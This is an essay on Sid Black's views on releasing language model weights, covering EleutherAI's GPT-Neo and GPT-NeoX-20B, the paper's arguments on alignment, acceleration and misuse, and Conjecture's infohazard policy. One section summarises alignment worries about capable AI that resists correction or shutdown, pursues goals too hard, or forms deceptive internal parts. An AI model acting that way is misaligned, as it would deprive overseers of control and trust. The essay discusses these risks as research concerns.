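# Sid Black's views on open-sourcing large language models

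## Sid Black's open models and what he said about them

Sid Black is a machine-learning engineer who co-founded two organisations with nearly opposite approaches to publishing. EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a group of volunteers who wanted to build large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next) and give them away. Black led the engineering of its GPT-Neo and GPT-NeoX-20B models. When GPT-NeoX-20B came out in February 2022, it was the largest model of its kind that anyone could download. Black then co-founded Conjecture, an AI safety company that by default published neither its models nor research that might make AI more powerful.

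This suggests that Black may have changed his mind about open-sourcing language models, but he wrote very little on the subject under his own name. Most of the relevant texts are joint work or the work of Connor Leahy, who co-founded both organisations with him, so it is important to distinguish Black's own statements from the others.

### Weights, and what a user can do with them

A language model consists of code, which specifies a long series of calculations, and weights, the learned numbers used in them. The weights start out more or less random. The training program feeds the model some text, measures how badly it predicted the next word, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction, and repeats this many thousands of times. Anyone with the trained weights and compatible code can run, inspect and alter the model.

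A model has open weights if anyone may download the file that contains them. People often call such a model "open source", but strictly, the term also covers the code and the training data. Meta, for instance, published the weights of its FairSeq language models but not the training data, so outsiders could not check how often a given sum had appeared in it.

In 2020, the usual alternative to releasing a model's weights was an API, through which customers send text to the company's servers and get text back without receiving the weights. In *GPT-NeoX-20B*, a draft paper of February 2022, Black, Biderman and colleagues grant that some safety research needs only an API. Other kinds need the weights. Interpretability, the study of how a model works inside, relies on reading and changing both the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes as it produces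 an answer. A researcher who suspects that one layer of a model stores a particular fact can record the activations there, edit the weights, and see whether the answer changes. Many methods for making models more controllable or robust also require further training, which an API may not offer. A company can also alter or withdraw a model behind an API at any time, while a downloaded copy stays available and unchanged.

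The EleutherAI team ran into these limits when it compared its model with OpenAI's GPT-3. In the fuller version of *GPT-NeoX-20B* that followed in April, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) had to rely on estimated sizes for the models behind OpenAI's interface, because OpenAI had not confirmed them. They tested the open models with and without five worked examples before each question, but could afford to test GPT-3 only without the examples.

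Open weights can be used for bad aims as easily as good ones, and the term "dual use" covers two worries here. One is misuse, where someone downloads a model and uses it to produce propaganda or spam. The other is that the same work can advance both alignment research and capabilities research. Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, including when the systems are very capable, while capabilities research makes them more powerful. Black and colleagues give the example of language models that help people do alignment research by brainstorming or drafting papers, and concede that building such tools could speed up capabilities research too.

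### EleutherAI's founding and first releases

In mid-2020, OpenAI described GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters (for most purposes, another word for weights). InfoQ (2021) reported that OpenAI gave developers an API and did not release the trained model files. VentureBeat reported in early 2021 that OpenAI had licensed the model exclusively to Microsoft, one of its investors.

On 3 July 2020 Leahy posted a link to a research paper on a Discord chat server and suggested that the people there "give OpenAI a run for their money". Leo Gao replied "this but unironically". EleutherAI's *FAQ* gives this exchange as the group's origin. Leahy, Gao and Black then set up their own server, which they called LibreAI but soon renamed EleutherAI, after the Greek word for liberty. EleutherAI describes it as a place for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 openly.

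It is hard to judge how much principle was behind this at the start. In a retrospective on its first year, EleutherAI (2021) called safety research a primary motivation, but also recalled that the founders had not expected to get very far and had nothing better to do at the height of a pandemic. According to the early FAQ, the code for GPT-Neo was under an open-source licence, but the licensing of the models was still undecided. The FAQ also describes a division of labour in which Leahy had set the "alignment vision and general direction", Gao led work on the training data, and Black led the training of models.

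The group first released a dataset, the Pile, at the end of 2020. It contained more than 825 gibibytes of text from 22 sources, including medical papers, court opinions, computer code, books and film subtitles. Gao was the first author of the accompanying paper and Black was the third.

Computing power was a harder problem. Leahy had access to Google's specialised chips through a research programme, but the team calculated that training a model like GPT-3 on them would take more than two years. In January 2021 Stella Biderman, who became the group's main coordinator, announced a deal with the cloud company CoreWeave. CoreWeave would lend the hardware, and no money would change hands. In return, EleutherAI would thank the company prominently, try to produce a smaller version of the model, and "publish the weights for anyone to use". According to Biderman, the group had planned to publish the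 weights anyway. But publication was now also part of the deal, so the later release may not purely reflect anyone's convictions.

EleutherAI released GPT-Neo on 21 March 2021 in two sizes, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, with Black as first author and the weights free to download. The team had regarded both models as practice for something much bigger and had left them in storage for months, so the public's enthusiasm surprised them. GPT-J-6B, with 6 billion parameters, followed in June 2021. Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki trained it on Google's chips with new code while Black's project waited for hardware. Wang reported that it performed about as well as the GPT-3 model of similar size.

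### GPT-NeoX-20B

By spring 2021 the GPT-NeoX code could in principle train a model as large as GPT-3, but the team had nothing to run it on because of a worldwide shortage of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI training). When CoreWeave's cluster was ready, the team trained a model of 20 billion parameters, roughly a ninth of GPT-3's size, on 96 GPUs in twelve servers. Training took 1,830 hours, or about eleven weeks. The team had meant to finish by the end of 2021, but the model was still improving after one pass through the Pile, so they started a second pass and stopped in late January 2022.

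EleutherAI announced GPT-NeoX-20B on 2 February 2022 and released the weights on 9 February, under a licence that permits commercial use. It delayed the release to thank the donors of computing power. During that week the public could use the model only through a paid inference service run by CoreWeave and a partner, the kind of access that EleutherAI existed to improve on.

Besides the final weights, the team published the code for training and testing the model. The Pile was already public, so GPT-NeoX-20B comes close to open source in the strict sense. The team also promised checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, from every 1,000 steps of the 150,000-step run. Researchers can use these to study how an ability develops. Saving the checkpoints filled up the storage and crashed the run more than once. In a retrospective about a year later, EleutherAI said it would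 give the partial checkpoints to anyone who asked and had so far received "zero serious requests".

Black and colleagues compared GPT-NeoX-20B with its nearest open competitor, the largest FairSeq model, which had 13 billion parameters. Across 32 evaluations, GPT-NeoX-20B did better on 22, worse on four, and the same within the margin of error on six. Some of their scores appear below, as percentages of correct answers when the models were given no worked examples. DaVinci was the strongest GPT-3 model then available through OpenAI's API.

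| Task | FairSeq 13B | GPT-NeoX-20B | GPT-3 DaVinci |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (supply the last word of a passage) | 70.9 | 72.0 | 75.2 |
| HellaSwag (pick the sensible continuation) | 55.4 | 53.5 | 59.2 |
| ARC Challenge (school science questions) | 34.5 | 38.0 | 43.5 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 27.0 | 25.9 | 40.9 |
| Two-digit subtraction | 1.5 | 68.0 | 58.0 |

The arithmetic result is a striking exception, which Black and his co-authors tentatively attribute to the amount of mathematics in the Pile. The model did worst against FairSeq on HellaSwag, and they could not explain why. The first announcement had put GPT-NeoX-20B slightly behind FairSeq on average across language tasks. EleutherAI later blamed a bug in the code that joined the pieces of the model together, though the HellaSwag deficit remains in the April paper.

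GPT-NeoX-20B was well behind the most capable models of its time. GPT-3 was already more than eighteen months old and still outperformed it almost everywhere. Other companies had announced models of over 500 billion parameters. By the team's own count, GPT-NeoX-20B was the thirteenth largest dense language model in the world (dense models use all their weights for every word). It was the largest dense GPT-type model with public weights, a much narrower distinction. The gap mattered to the argument for releasing it, because leading developers could learn less from a model well behind their own.

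### Whose views the record shows

*GPT-NeoX-20B* lists Black first among its seventeen authors and explicitly defends releasing the weights. That defence is not clearly Black's own, because the published list of contributions credits "Alignment Implications" to Gao, Leahy, Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell. The list describes Black as "lead developer and overall point person for the project". It includes him under training infrastructure, scaling experiments, positional embeddings (the part of the model that tracks word order) and evaluations, and credits him alone with building the tokenizer, which cuts text into the units the model reads.

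In the February draft, the case for release is in the same chapter as the alignment material, so those four probably wrote most of it. In April, the authors moved a shorter, sharper version into the main text under the heading "Releasing a 20B Parameter LLM". The list has no entry for that section, so Black may have written all, some or none of it.

The other main text from this period is *Why Release a Large Language Model?*, the 2021 essay in which EleutherAI answered critics of its plans. It uses "we" throughout, but both versions of the GPT-NeoX-20B paper cite Leahy as its author. The essay ends with a warning not to treat it as a full account of what the group's various members believed.

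The remaining sources are Black's own Discord messages, some of which EleutherAI quoted in its retrospectives. They are mostly practical. In March 2021 he announced that the team had "(finally) released the weights" of the two GPT-Neo models, which had been "sitting around on our hard drives for ages". He explained how to run them and how to train them further on one's own data, offered help to anyone who got stuck, and gave an update on the next project. He did not say why the weights should be public. Earlier messages are mostly complaints about a software library. In February 2022, during the rush to finish the paper, he marvelled that "4 of us combined can't sort a list of strings" even though the team could build a state-of-the-art model.

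His announcement of GPT-NeoX-20B is the most interesting of these because it can be compared with the official one. EleutherAI's (2022) blog post opens with the same long sentence that Black used, about a year of shipping delays and "aggressively boring debugging". EleutherAI then says it hopes access to models of this size will help research on the safe use of AI. Black leaves this out and gives only the release date, thanks to CoreWeave and a link to the post. The omission need not mean he was indifferent to the safety argument, since a short notice that links to the full version hardly needs to repeat it. The shared wording also suggests that even this announcement was partly written collectively.

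Journalists and podcasters went to Leahy for comment. He is the only person VentureBeat quoted by name, and he spoke to The Batch for *Language Models Want to Be Free*, a newsletter item on the GPT-3 replication. He was also the guest on The Gradient Podcast's *Connor Leahy on EleutherAI, Replicating GPT-2/GPT-3, AI Risk and Alignment* (2022), which came out the day after the GPT-NeoX-20B announcement. The first-year retrospective closes with personal reflections by Gao and Leahy, but none by Black. When Leahy and Black stepped down from EleutherAI to concentrate on Conjecture, the farewell it published was Leahy's, which mentioned Black as his "friend, colleague, and fellow EAI founder".

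No known interview, talk or quoted message from before May 2022 shows Black, speaking for himself, arguing for or against open weights. Posts on his personal Twitter and LessWrong accounts may contain such an argument.

Black is the first author of a paper that calls the public release its most important contribution. He gave his address as a contact for the paper and did much of the work that made the release possible, so he is very unlikely to have opposed the decision. But people sign joint papers without holding every view in them, especially in sections that somebody else drafted. His co-authorship doesn't show which of the paper's reasons persuaded him, or whether he would have released a model that was closer to the frontier.

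## The case for releasing GPT-NeoX-20B

Black and his co-authors defended the release in both versions of their paper. The February 2022 draft explains their reasoning about alignment most fully, and the April version adds a discussion of misuse. Black may not have written any of these passages, so the reasons are the group's rather than his in particular.

### Why alignment researchers would need the model

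In February, Black and colleagues started from the belief that transformative AI (roughly, AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did) is approaching and will do catastrophic damage if its values differ from ours. They worried that a very capable system would pursue its goal so hard that small mistakes in specifying the goal would become large ones, and that it would resist correction or shutdown. Even with the right goal, it might develop deceptive parts with their own objectives. They did not think any existing model was dangerous in this way.

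The next premise is that the first such systems may work much like GPT-3. Most earlier alignment research was theoretical and left open how such systems would be built, because nobody knew. Given the progress of language models, the authors saw a "significant chance" that existing techniques would be enough to build them. They therefore favoured "prosaic alignment", which studies how to align AI built mainly with existing methods. If this premise is wrong, experiments on GPT-NeoX-20B may reveal little about the systems that matter. The authors acknowledged that it "is not the system we need to align" and hoped only that some results would carry over.

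Such experiments require large models, since some abilities appear, sometimes abruptly, only above a certain size. The authors wrote that many properties of transformative AI cannot be studied in models that "can barely form coherent sentences", and they wanted researchers to have models "as close to the cutting edge as possible". But only large organisations could afford to train them, and far fewer people there worked mainly on alignment than on capabilities. Interpretability and some other research also requires access to a model's weights, so publishing those of a large model would let outsiders take part.

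The draft lists five kinds of research that the model might help with:

- Interpretability, in the hope of catching deceptive behaviour inside a model before it shows up in the world.
- Using a language model to score another AI's behaviour during training, in place of a human judge. A model trained on human writing may have absorbed a useful picture of human values.
- Getting a model to write out its reasoning in steps that people can check. The authors warn that the written steps may have nothing to do with how the model reaches its answer.
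- Prompting a model with a story about a character who pursues a goal, and testing whether the simulated character is less inclined to seek power than an AI trained to maximise a reward.
- Building tools that help people do alignment research.

The first item on the list requires the weights, and the second usually involves further training. Researchers could do much of the rest through a good API, so the list is a stronger argument for access to large models than for open weights specifically.

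In April, Black and colleagues wrote that the benefits were "not hypothetical" and cited seven works that earlier public releases had made possible. Two concern the internal workings of models. A blogger called nostalgebraist developed the "logit lens", which shows a model's provisional predictions of the next word at each layer, and Meng and colleagues located individual facts in a GPT model and edited them. Three more, by Carlini, Kandpal, Zhang and their colleagues, concern how models memorise their training text and what that means for privacy. Lin, Hilton and Evans tested whether models repeat common human falsehoods. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe examined misogyny and pornography in datasets that pair images with text.

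This is good evidence that researchers outside the big companies use what others publish, but weaker evidence for releasing this model. The study of image datasets is an argument for open data. Research on memorisation also benefits from open data, because the surest way to know that a model has copied a passage is to find it in the training set. The February draft described nostalgebraist as a user of "our previous models", but the logit lens post dates from 2020, before EleutherAI had released any models. The April wording drops the "our".

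The April version also appeals to AI ethics, a field that focuses more on the harms of present technology than on future superhuman systems. The authors argue that when a few companies own all the large models, those companies also control who can examine them, which makes independent evaluation impossible in practice. GPT-3 was then the only larger model the public could use, and its users had to pay for it and could not see its training data.

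Even with the weights published, not everyone could run the model. The cheapest way to run it was on two high-end gaming graphics cards or one professional card, and training it further took much more hardware. Black and his co-authors called the release a beginning and offered to help researchers who lacked the hardware.

### How much the release would speed up AI

Black and his co-authors accepted that the release might accelerate capabilities research and leave less time to solve alignment. Since they saw no way to halt capabilities research altogether, they thought the sensible aim was to do work that advances alignment more than capabilities. Suppose, for example, that alignment needs ten more years of work and dangerous AI is eight years away. A release that saves alignment researchers one year and brings dangerous AI six months closer would cut the shortfall from two years to eighteen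 months. If it saved them six months and brought dangerous AI a year closer, the shortfall would grow to two and a half years. Black and his co-authors estimated neither effect, but they gave two reasons for thinking the acceleration would be small.

One argument for release was that GPT-NeoX-20B trailed the frontier. The organisations pursuing capabilities most aggressively had already built stronger models, so they had little use for this one. The benchmark results support this, but the argument applies only to those organisations, not to everyone else who might build on the model.

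The other reason was that the most valuable discovery, that making language models larger works, was already public. The GPT-NeoX-20B paper argues that this knowledge mainly drove capabilities research forward, and that any particular implementation was "very fungible", as shown by the number of groups that had since built their own.

Leahy had made the same point more forcefully in *Why Release a Large Language Model?*, his 2021 essay for EleutherAI. He claimed that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3's release was done the moment OpenAI published the paper, because the paper showed how simple such a model was to build. "The only secret was that it was possible," he wrote. He named six other large models, from American, Chinese and Korean developers, and cited an OpenAI estimate that it would be at most about six months ahead of anyone trying to replicate its work. He argued that if volunteers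 with donated computers could build such a model in their free time, almost anyone could.

The 99% is not a measurement, and Leahy does not say how he arrived at it. The list of rival models shows that well-funded organisations could copy GPT-3 once they knew it worked, but not that the weights are worth little to people without that kind of money. EleutherAI's experience suggests the weights are valuable to such people, since a skilled team with donated hardware took until 2022 to produce a model far smaller than GPT-3. Elsewhere in the February draft, Black and colleagues complain that many aspects of training large models are "effectively a folk art", known only to staff at a few private companies. If so, the implementation was not very fungible, and publishing a working model with its code and settings would share some of that knowledge.

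Leahy had once given more weight to the head start a published model provides. In 2019 he trained a replica of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, and decided not to release it. He explained in an *Addendum* that although his model was weak, it might serve as a "shortcut" to a stronger one, because someone could start from it and save a good deal of computing power. The same is true of GPT-NeoX-20B, but by 2022 more organisations did not need a shortcut.

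### Misuse

The fear that someone will use a model for propaganda or spam is a separate matter, because a model far behind the frontier can still write convincing spam. In a statement that CoreWeave published with the release, Leahy said that these models could already cause "clear harms", from spam and astroturfing (faking grassroots support) to chatbot addiction, but that the benefits to safety research outweighed the risks.

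In the April paper, Black and colleagues found it curious that people who opposed releasing language models did not propose giving them up themselves, and only wanted to keep them from others. They did not think anyone should take this position seriously. They wrote that companies and governments rich enough to train such models were "overwhelmingly more likely to do large scale harm" with them than "a random individual".

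That may well be true, but it doesn't follow that wider access adds no harm. Governments and companies can do as much harm after the weights are published as before, so any harm individuals do is added to theirs. A random individual is also the wrong comparison, because most people who download a model will do nothing bad with it. The danger comes from the few who want to run a fraud or a propaganda campaign and could not have trained a model themselves. The argument shows only that restriction is not enough to prevent misuse, which is all the paper's introduction claims when it calls secrecy "insufficient to prevent misuse".

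To establish that release does little harm overall, the authors would need to show either that the extra users have little effect or that openness helps defenders more than attackers. Leahy's 2021 essay for EleutherAI addresses both. He expected the most dangerous 1% of actors to cause more than 99% of the damage, and thought it futile to try to keep the technology from them because they could get it anyway. That is true of a state intelligence service, but not of a small group that is malicious and poor. His remark about troll farms is more persuasive. They were already cheap and easy to run, and social media algorithms already spread disinformation, so a mediocre text generator might add little to what a propagandist could do without it.

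Leahy compared language models to "Photoshop for text". Society did not respond to doctored photographs by banning Photoshop or restricting research on image manipulation, and he thought people would likewise have to study machine-written propaganda to develop countermeasures. He dismissed commercial APIs as something close to security theatre, since they cost large companies little and let them claim to have contributed to safety. But a company that runs an API can cut off a spammer, which EleutherAI could not do. The Decoder reported that EleutherAI described GPT-NeoX-20B as a research object and advised against deploying it without careful testing, but the licence allowed users to ignore this advice.

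### Where the argument stops

The authors defended this particular release rather than open weights in general. In both versions of the paper, they wrote that the argument "hinges crucially on the particular circumstances of this release", and urged anyone thinking of releasing a powerful model to consider carefully what to release, how and when. In the 2021 essay, Leahy wrote that EleutherAI would not release a model of truly unprecedented size, say one quadrillion parameters, because nobody could tell in advance what it would be able to do.

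A quadrillion parameters is 50,000 times the size of GPT-NeoX-20B, so people could still disagree about releasing many models between those sizes. Answering questions about Conjecture in 2022, Leahy set a limit much closer to GPT-NeoX-20B, saying that EleutherAI would not release a model that surpassed the state of the art.

Several of the premises would not hold for a frontier model. Rival developers would gain a lot, because they would get a better model than their own. Even if they already knew such a model was possible, the weights would save them the months and money needed to train one. Leahy's reassurance about safety would not apply either. He was confident that models of GPT-3's size were not "world-endingly dangerous" because GPT-3 had been around for a while and nothing terrible had happened, and a frontier model has no such record. And no one could say that the most dangerous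 actors already had something just as good.

The claim that alignment researchers need access, on the other hand, would become stronger for a frontier model, because it is closer to the systems they are worried about. Releasing a model nearer the frontier therefore increases both the benefit to alignment research and the risk of acceleration. For both parts of the case to hold, GPT-NeoX-20B had to be large enough to be worth studying but too weak to matter to OpenAI or Google.

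Relying on the gap is also a problem because a model that trails the frontier today may be far more capable than anything that existed two years ago. Under the "trailing" argument, it could still be released as long as some company had a better one in private. Only the argument from GPT-3's harmless record provides anything like a fixed limit on how capable a released model may be.

### Objections at the time

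Critics could object that GPT-NeoX-20B advanced what everyone else could do, even if it did not advance the frontier. Hobbhahn and Räuker discussed EleutherAI in a forum post on whether safety-minded groups should risk accelerating AI. An EleutherAI member replied that the group's models were far behind the frontier and contributed very little to capabilities, and that alignment research with any real chance of applying to artificial general intelligence might well need large models. Another commenter supported the release on the whole but pointed out that access that helps aligned researchers can also help non-aligned ones.

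The small share of AI research devoted to safety strengthens this objection. From keyword searches of papers published in 2021, Hobbhahn and Räuker counted 533 on safety and at least 35,000 on AI and machine learning generally, and put the ratio at roughly one in a hundred. If an open model's users divide in similar proportions, nearly all of them will be working on something other than safety. The case for release could still hold, because a student who builds a chatbot on an old model hardly affects when dangerous AI arrives, while an interpretability researcher may have no substitute for that model. But even if the other users contribute little to capabilities on average, there could be enough of them to outweigh the safety researchers' larger contributions to alignment.

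In the April appendix, Black and colleagues counted wider access as a reason to release the model. They expected the release to benefit mainly people with less funding and infrastructure, and called this a key factor in their decision. They also began to distinguish research that pushes the state of the art from another kind, but the sentence breaks off before naming it.

Another worry was precedent. One commenter later said that people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, had persuaded Leahy to withhold his GPT-2 replica in 2019 because publishing it would set a bad precedent. A group that releases a harmless model on principle may make it harder for the next group to hold back a dangerous one. EleutherAI said it had no such principle. After co-founding Conjecture, Leahy told the interviewer Michaël Trazzi that EleutherAI's policy had always been to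 open specific things for specific reasons. He added that some open-source groups descended from EleutherAI did favour openness by default, and that he strongly disagreed with them. His account clears EleutherAI of favouring openness by default, but it also suggests that others copied its practice of releasing models without the conditions it applied.

Finally, nobody can take back a model once people have downloaded it. If someone later finds a way to make GPT-NeoX-20B more dangerous, they could use it on any copy. Leahy agreed with the general point, calling the spread of information "a one-way street" when he explained Conjecture's policy. By his 2021 reasoning, a model weaker than GPT-3 is unlikely to turn out catastrophic, though releasing one could still be a smaller mistake. He told Trazzi that releasing GPT-J "may have been a mistake" but that he did not think it was, citing its use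 in interpretability research he admired.

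## Conjecture's rule against publishing by default

Black, Leahy and Gabriel Alfour announced Conjecture on 8 April 2022, two months after EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B. The London company would do alignment research and pay for it with venture capital and later with products. Conjecture (2022) promised to post regularly on the Alignment Forum, a website for such research, but described its publication model as "non-disclosure-by-default". It would first review every piece of work internally for infohazards, by which it means information whose spread would speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can).

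### Leahy's explanation

The next day Adam Shimi, a Conjecture researcher, opened a question thread called *AMA Conjecture, A New Alignment Startup* (2022). One reader wrote that non-disclosure seemed the opposite of what EleutherAI did. Leahy replied there and gave a longer answer in a separate comment.

His central point was that publication is irreversible, while a private result can still be published a month later. Researchers often can't tell at first whether a result is dangerous, so a private default gives them time to find out instead of leaving them to do "retroactive damage control". Leahy said he wanted publishing to be a deliberate choice, not to make it as hard as possible.

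He also drew on EleutherAI's experience. The group had trouble with infohazards because it was a public community of volunteers. Leahy thought it had done very well, considering, at not pushing every interesting discovery, but such an open group could contain only so much.

Conjecture expected its research to produce more ideas that it would need to keep from spreading. Leahy considered it "almost guaranteed" that serious work on aligning language models would turn up ideas for making them more powerful. A model that ignores its instructions is not very useful, so a method that makes it follow them may also make it more capable.

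Conjecture also would not release its models by default, though it might make exceptions case by case after consulting alignment researchers outside the company.

Waiting to publish is a good policy when the delay does little harm. But Conjecture thought AGI might arrive soon, in which case keeping a useful result from other alignment researchers for even a few months is a significant loss. In the question thread, for example, Charlie Steiner asked whether interpretability tools developed now would also work on more general systems that act in the real world. Leahy said yes, but that explaining why might be infohazardous and he wanted to run it through the internal review first. Somebody later asked how the review had turned out and got no answer in the thread, so outsiders could not tell whether Conjecture was withholding a dangerous insight or had forgotten the question.

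### The infohazard policy of July 2022

In July 2022 Conjecture published its internal rules on its website, as the *Information Hazard Policy*, and on a forum, with added commentary. In the forum version, it gave accountability as one reason for publishing them: "shame on us if we break this principle". It also hoped that other organisations would adopt similar rules, because two labs can talk more freely when each knows what the other will keep confidential.

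The policy has three levels of disclosure:

| Level | Who may know | What it takes to open the project further |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Individuals on a written list | Every member and the infohazard coordinator agree to make it private |
| Private | Particular groups, such as Conjecture's staff or another lab | Every member agrees to make it public, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders approves |
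| Public | Anyone | Nothing |

Every secret or private project had an access document, which listed who knew about it and which details they could share more widely. Leahy, the infohazard coordinator, had access to all of these projects. He and the project's leader would choose the secrecy level of each new project, and anything that could conceivably advance capabilities would start out secret. If an employee asked for secrecy, Leahy had to justify any refusal.

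Making a private project public was much harder. Conjecture was considering Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and other alignment researchers as the trusted outsiders, but was still waiting for people to confirm when it posted the policy. A single reluctant member could block publication. A project that began as public did not have to go through this procedure. Anyone, including a founder, who deliberately leaked an infohazard would lose their job.

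If Leahy could no longer serve as coordinator, the job would pass to Alfour, then to Black, then to Shimi. The website version lists job titles instead of names, with chief technology officer in Black's place. His colleagues evidently trusted him to enforce the rules and, if necessary, to know every secret. It is less clear whether he helped write the rules, since Conjecture thanks its whole team for comments without saying who drafted what.

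Conjecture used a calculation to explain why it kept secrets even from its own staff. If each of 30 people independently has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 succeed is about 74%. It falls to 21% if each person's chance is 95%, and to 4% if it is 90%. Limiting access to fewer people helps a lot, because five people with a 95% chance each would all succeed 77% of the time.

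The percentages are illustrative, and colleagues don't keep or leak secrets independently of one another. People who share careful habits will tend to all keep the secret, so a leak is somewhat less likely than calculated, but adding a person to the list can never make the secret safer.

The policy covers only information that would speed up progress towards AGI. It does not cover misuse, so it would not apply to a model that writes excellent spam but doesn't help anyone build a better model. Conjecture gives five examples of infohazards: code that trains networks faster, a technique for doing so, a theory that leads to such a technique, the fact that Conjecture has used a published technique for faster training, and the fact that it is interested in using one. Conjecture worried that its interest would draw other people's attention to the technique.

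None of the policy's five examples is a set of weights. In this respect the policy is close to Leahy's 2021 argument for releasing models. He argued that GPT-3 did its damage by showing that such a model was possible. Someone who believed this could publish the weights of a model built by familiar methods and still refuse to say which new training method looked promising.

Readers of the forum post mostly welcomed the policy but worried about how it would work in practice. A commenter from Lightcone, the organisation that runs the LessWrong forum, predicted that outside reviewers would take months over decisions that should take days. The commenter also thought Leahy would struggle to plan strategy if nobody else knew everything he knew, and suggested giving a second person access to all the secrets.

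### Whether the founders had changed their minds

The April version of the GPT-NeoX-20B paper came out within a week of Conjecture's announcement. Leahy said in the question thread that the company had been "in the making" for close to a year, so the planning overlapped with the model's training and release. This makes it unlikely that the founders started Conjecture because they regretted releasing GPT-NeoX-20B.

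Leahy called non-disclosure "a bit of change from EleutherAI", but in the same answer he defended EleutherAI's releases, saying that access to weights would help interpretability and alignment research more than it would hasten dangerous AI. When a forum author later suggested that his beliefs had changed, Leahy objected that Conjecture was "not a deep shift in my beliefs about open sourcing", and the author removed the phrase. Leahy added that EleutherAI had also delayed or withheld some discoveries because they were infohazards.

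There is still a good case that the founders' views changed. Conjecture promised not to push the capabilities frontier, so its models would be no more advanced than other companies' best, and probably less. The GPT-NeoX-20B paper had argued that releasing a model behind the frontier helps alignment more than it helps capabilities. If the founders still believed this, one would expect them to release Conjecture's models by default. Instead, they decided to withhold them unless there was a reason to release.

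Asked how Conjecture differed from Redwood Research, another alignment organisation, Leahy said that Conjecture needed its own models because some properties might appear only in models close to the state of the art, most of which were private. EleutherAI had responded to this problem by trying to give everyone a large model. Conjecture's solution was to train one for itself, which did not help researchers elsewhere.

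One possible reply is that a model "close to the state of the art" is much closer to it than GPT-NeoX-20B ever was. Black and his co-authors had tied their argument to the circumstances of that release, and rivals would have learned more from a stronger model. Conjecture also had a commercial reason to keep its models private, because it planned to sell software built on them. Leahy did not give this as a reason for the rule, but it could explain why models were kept private by default, even if views about safety had not changed.

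The founders clearly changed their practice, since they now expected a justification for releasing a model rather than for withholding one. Leahy's answers suggest that he still approved of releasing a model like GPT-NeoX-20B but wanted much tighter control over new ideas and stronger models. The change in practice therefore does not show that the founders had come to regard GPT-NeoX-20B as a mistake.

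We can infer less about Black, because Leahy was speaking of his own beliefs when he denied a deep shift, and Black did not answer questions in the April thread. Black was, however, an author of a paper defending one release in the same month that he announced a company that would keep its research private by default. He probably thought the two were compatible, or at least did not find the conflict serious enough to keep him out of either. He may also have cared more about the research than about the publication rule, and accepted the rule as a condition of working with people he trusted.

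### Criticism of Conjecture

Some people doubted from the start that secrecy would be enough to keep Conjecture from speeding up AI. In the April thread, a commenter called Ofer pointed out that the company's website described it as an "artificial general intelligence company" and asked how it would convince rivals that it was not competing with them. Leahy admitted the wording was overzealous and promised to change it, but he had no concrete way to prove the company's intentions beyond stating them publicly and acting on them.

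The alignment researcher Ethan Perez also warned that profitable products can intensify a race between companies, even if nobody publishes the research behind them. Leahy replied that existing capabilities already allowed an almost unlimited choice of products, so Conjecture could make money without trying to beat other companies' models. Perez also thought that splitting alignment researchers among many organisations would make it harder for them to communicate, especially if one of them published little. Leahy said he wanted close contact with other labs and was already approaching them. The policy's private level later allowed some of this contact, since Conjecture could share a private project with another lab without publishing it.

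In June 2023 two anonymous critics posted a much harsher assessment. They considered the infohazard policy one of the strictest at any AI company, and stricter than they would recommend, but doubted that it would last. Leahy had withheld his GPT-2 replica, then argued for releasing models, and then adopted secrecy. As far as the critics knew, he or a majority of the owners could drop the policy, and investors might give them a reason to. They also worried that employees who could not see most of Conjecture's work would be unable to judge whether the company was making AI more dangerous.

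The critics thought EleutherAI could have compromised by giving vetted researchers early access to its models. They also argued that it had accelerated AI in ways other than releasing weights. They said the founder of Stability AI, which released image and language models, had recruited much of his first team from EleutherAI's chat server. If so, Leahy and Black would have underestimated how much a release would accelerate AI, even if they were right about the weights, because the open project also trained and gathered people who went on to do capabilities work.

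Conjecture called the post a "hit piece" and declined to answer it point by point. It said the critics should worry about OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, which were deliberately trying to build superintelligence, and offered to debate its strategy in public. It did not address the complaint that Leahy could overturn the infohazard policy.

Conjecture objected that its critics had treated a nuanced question, the costs and benefits of "releasing small open source models (pre-Chinchilla)", as rash behaviour. Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from early 2022, showed that a smaller model trained on more text could outperform a much larger one. The qualification "pre-Chinchilla" suggests that Conjecture might have judged such releases differently afterwards, because size had become a worse guide to a model's power. The reply is from the "Conjecture C-Suite" and names nobody, but that group would include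 Black if he was still chief technology officer.

### Black's publications after April 2022

On 23 November 2022 Leahy, Black, Alfour and Chris Scammell published a retrospective on Conjecture's first eight months (Conjecture, 2022). They reported that the infohazard policy bound all employees, and that many people had praised it. But no other organisation had publicly committed to anything similar, and as far as they knew only one had done so privately.

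Black and his three co-authors also thought they had spent too long polishing their research. They promised to publish faster, even if some of the results were "stupid", and encouraged other labs to share short experiments. They made an exception for infohazardous information, "which we will of course keep siloed". They repeated that Conjecture would not build models beyond the state of the art, but did not discuss releasing the weights of the models it did build. The statement is direct evidence that Black publicly endorsed secrecy about capabilities, though he was one of four authors.

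A week earlier, Black, Lee Sharkey and Beren Millidge had written *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research* (2022) for Conjecture. Researchers in this field try to work out the exact calculations by which a network produces its answers. The post compares the field with biology, where many researchers study the same few species, such as fruit flies and mice, so that they can build on each other's work. Black and his co-authors wanted a language model to serve the same purpose, and wrote that such models "should also be open source" so that independent researchers and people at different organisations could study the same network.

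Besides the final weights, they ideally wanted several copies of the model, trained from different random starting points, so that researchers could check whether a finding held in all of them. They also wanted many checkpoints, with a record of the text used at each training step, so that others could repeat the training exactly. GPT-NeoX-20B met some of these requirements, with its public training data and promised checkpoints, but they wrote that no such standard model had yet emerged for transformers, the type of network behind GPT.

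The same post advises researchers to be cautious about discussing some theoretical questions in public, such as why networks generalise beyond their training examples, because the answers might help people build more capable models. It advises the same caution about some experimental results in interpretability.

This is the most informative of Black's later texts on open weights, because it combines openness about a shared research model with discretion about ideas, much as Leahy had in April. But its authors were partly summarising conversations with researchers at several organisations, and the passage concerns models suited to research, some of them small. It is therefore weak evidence of whether Black would have released a model near the frontier.

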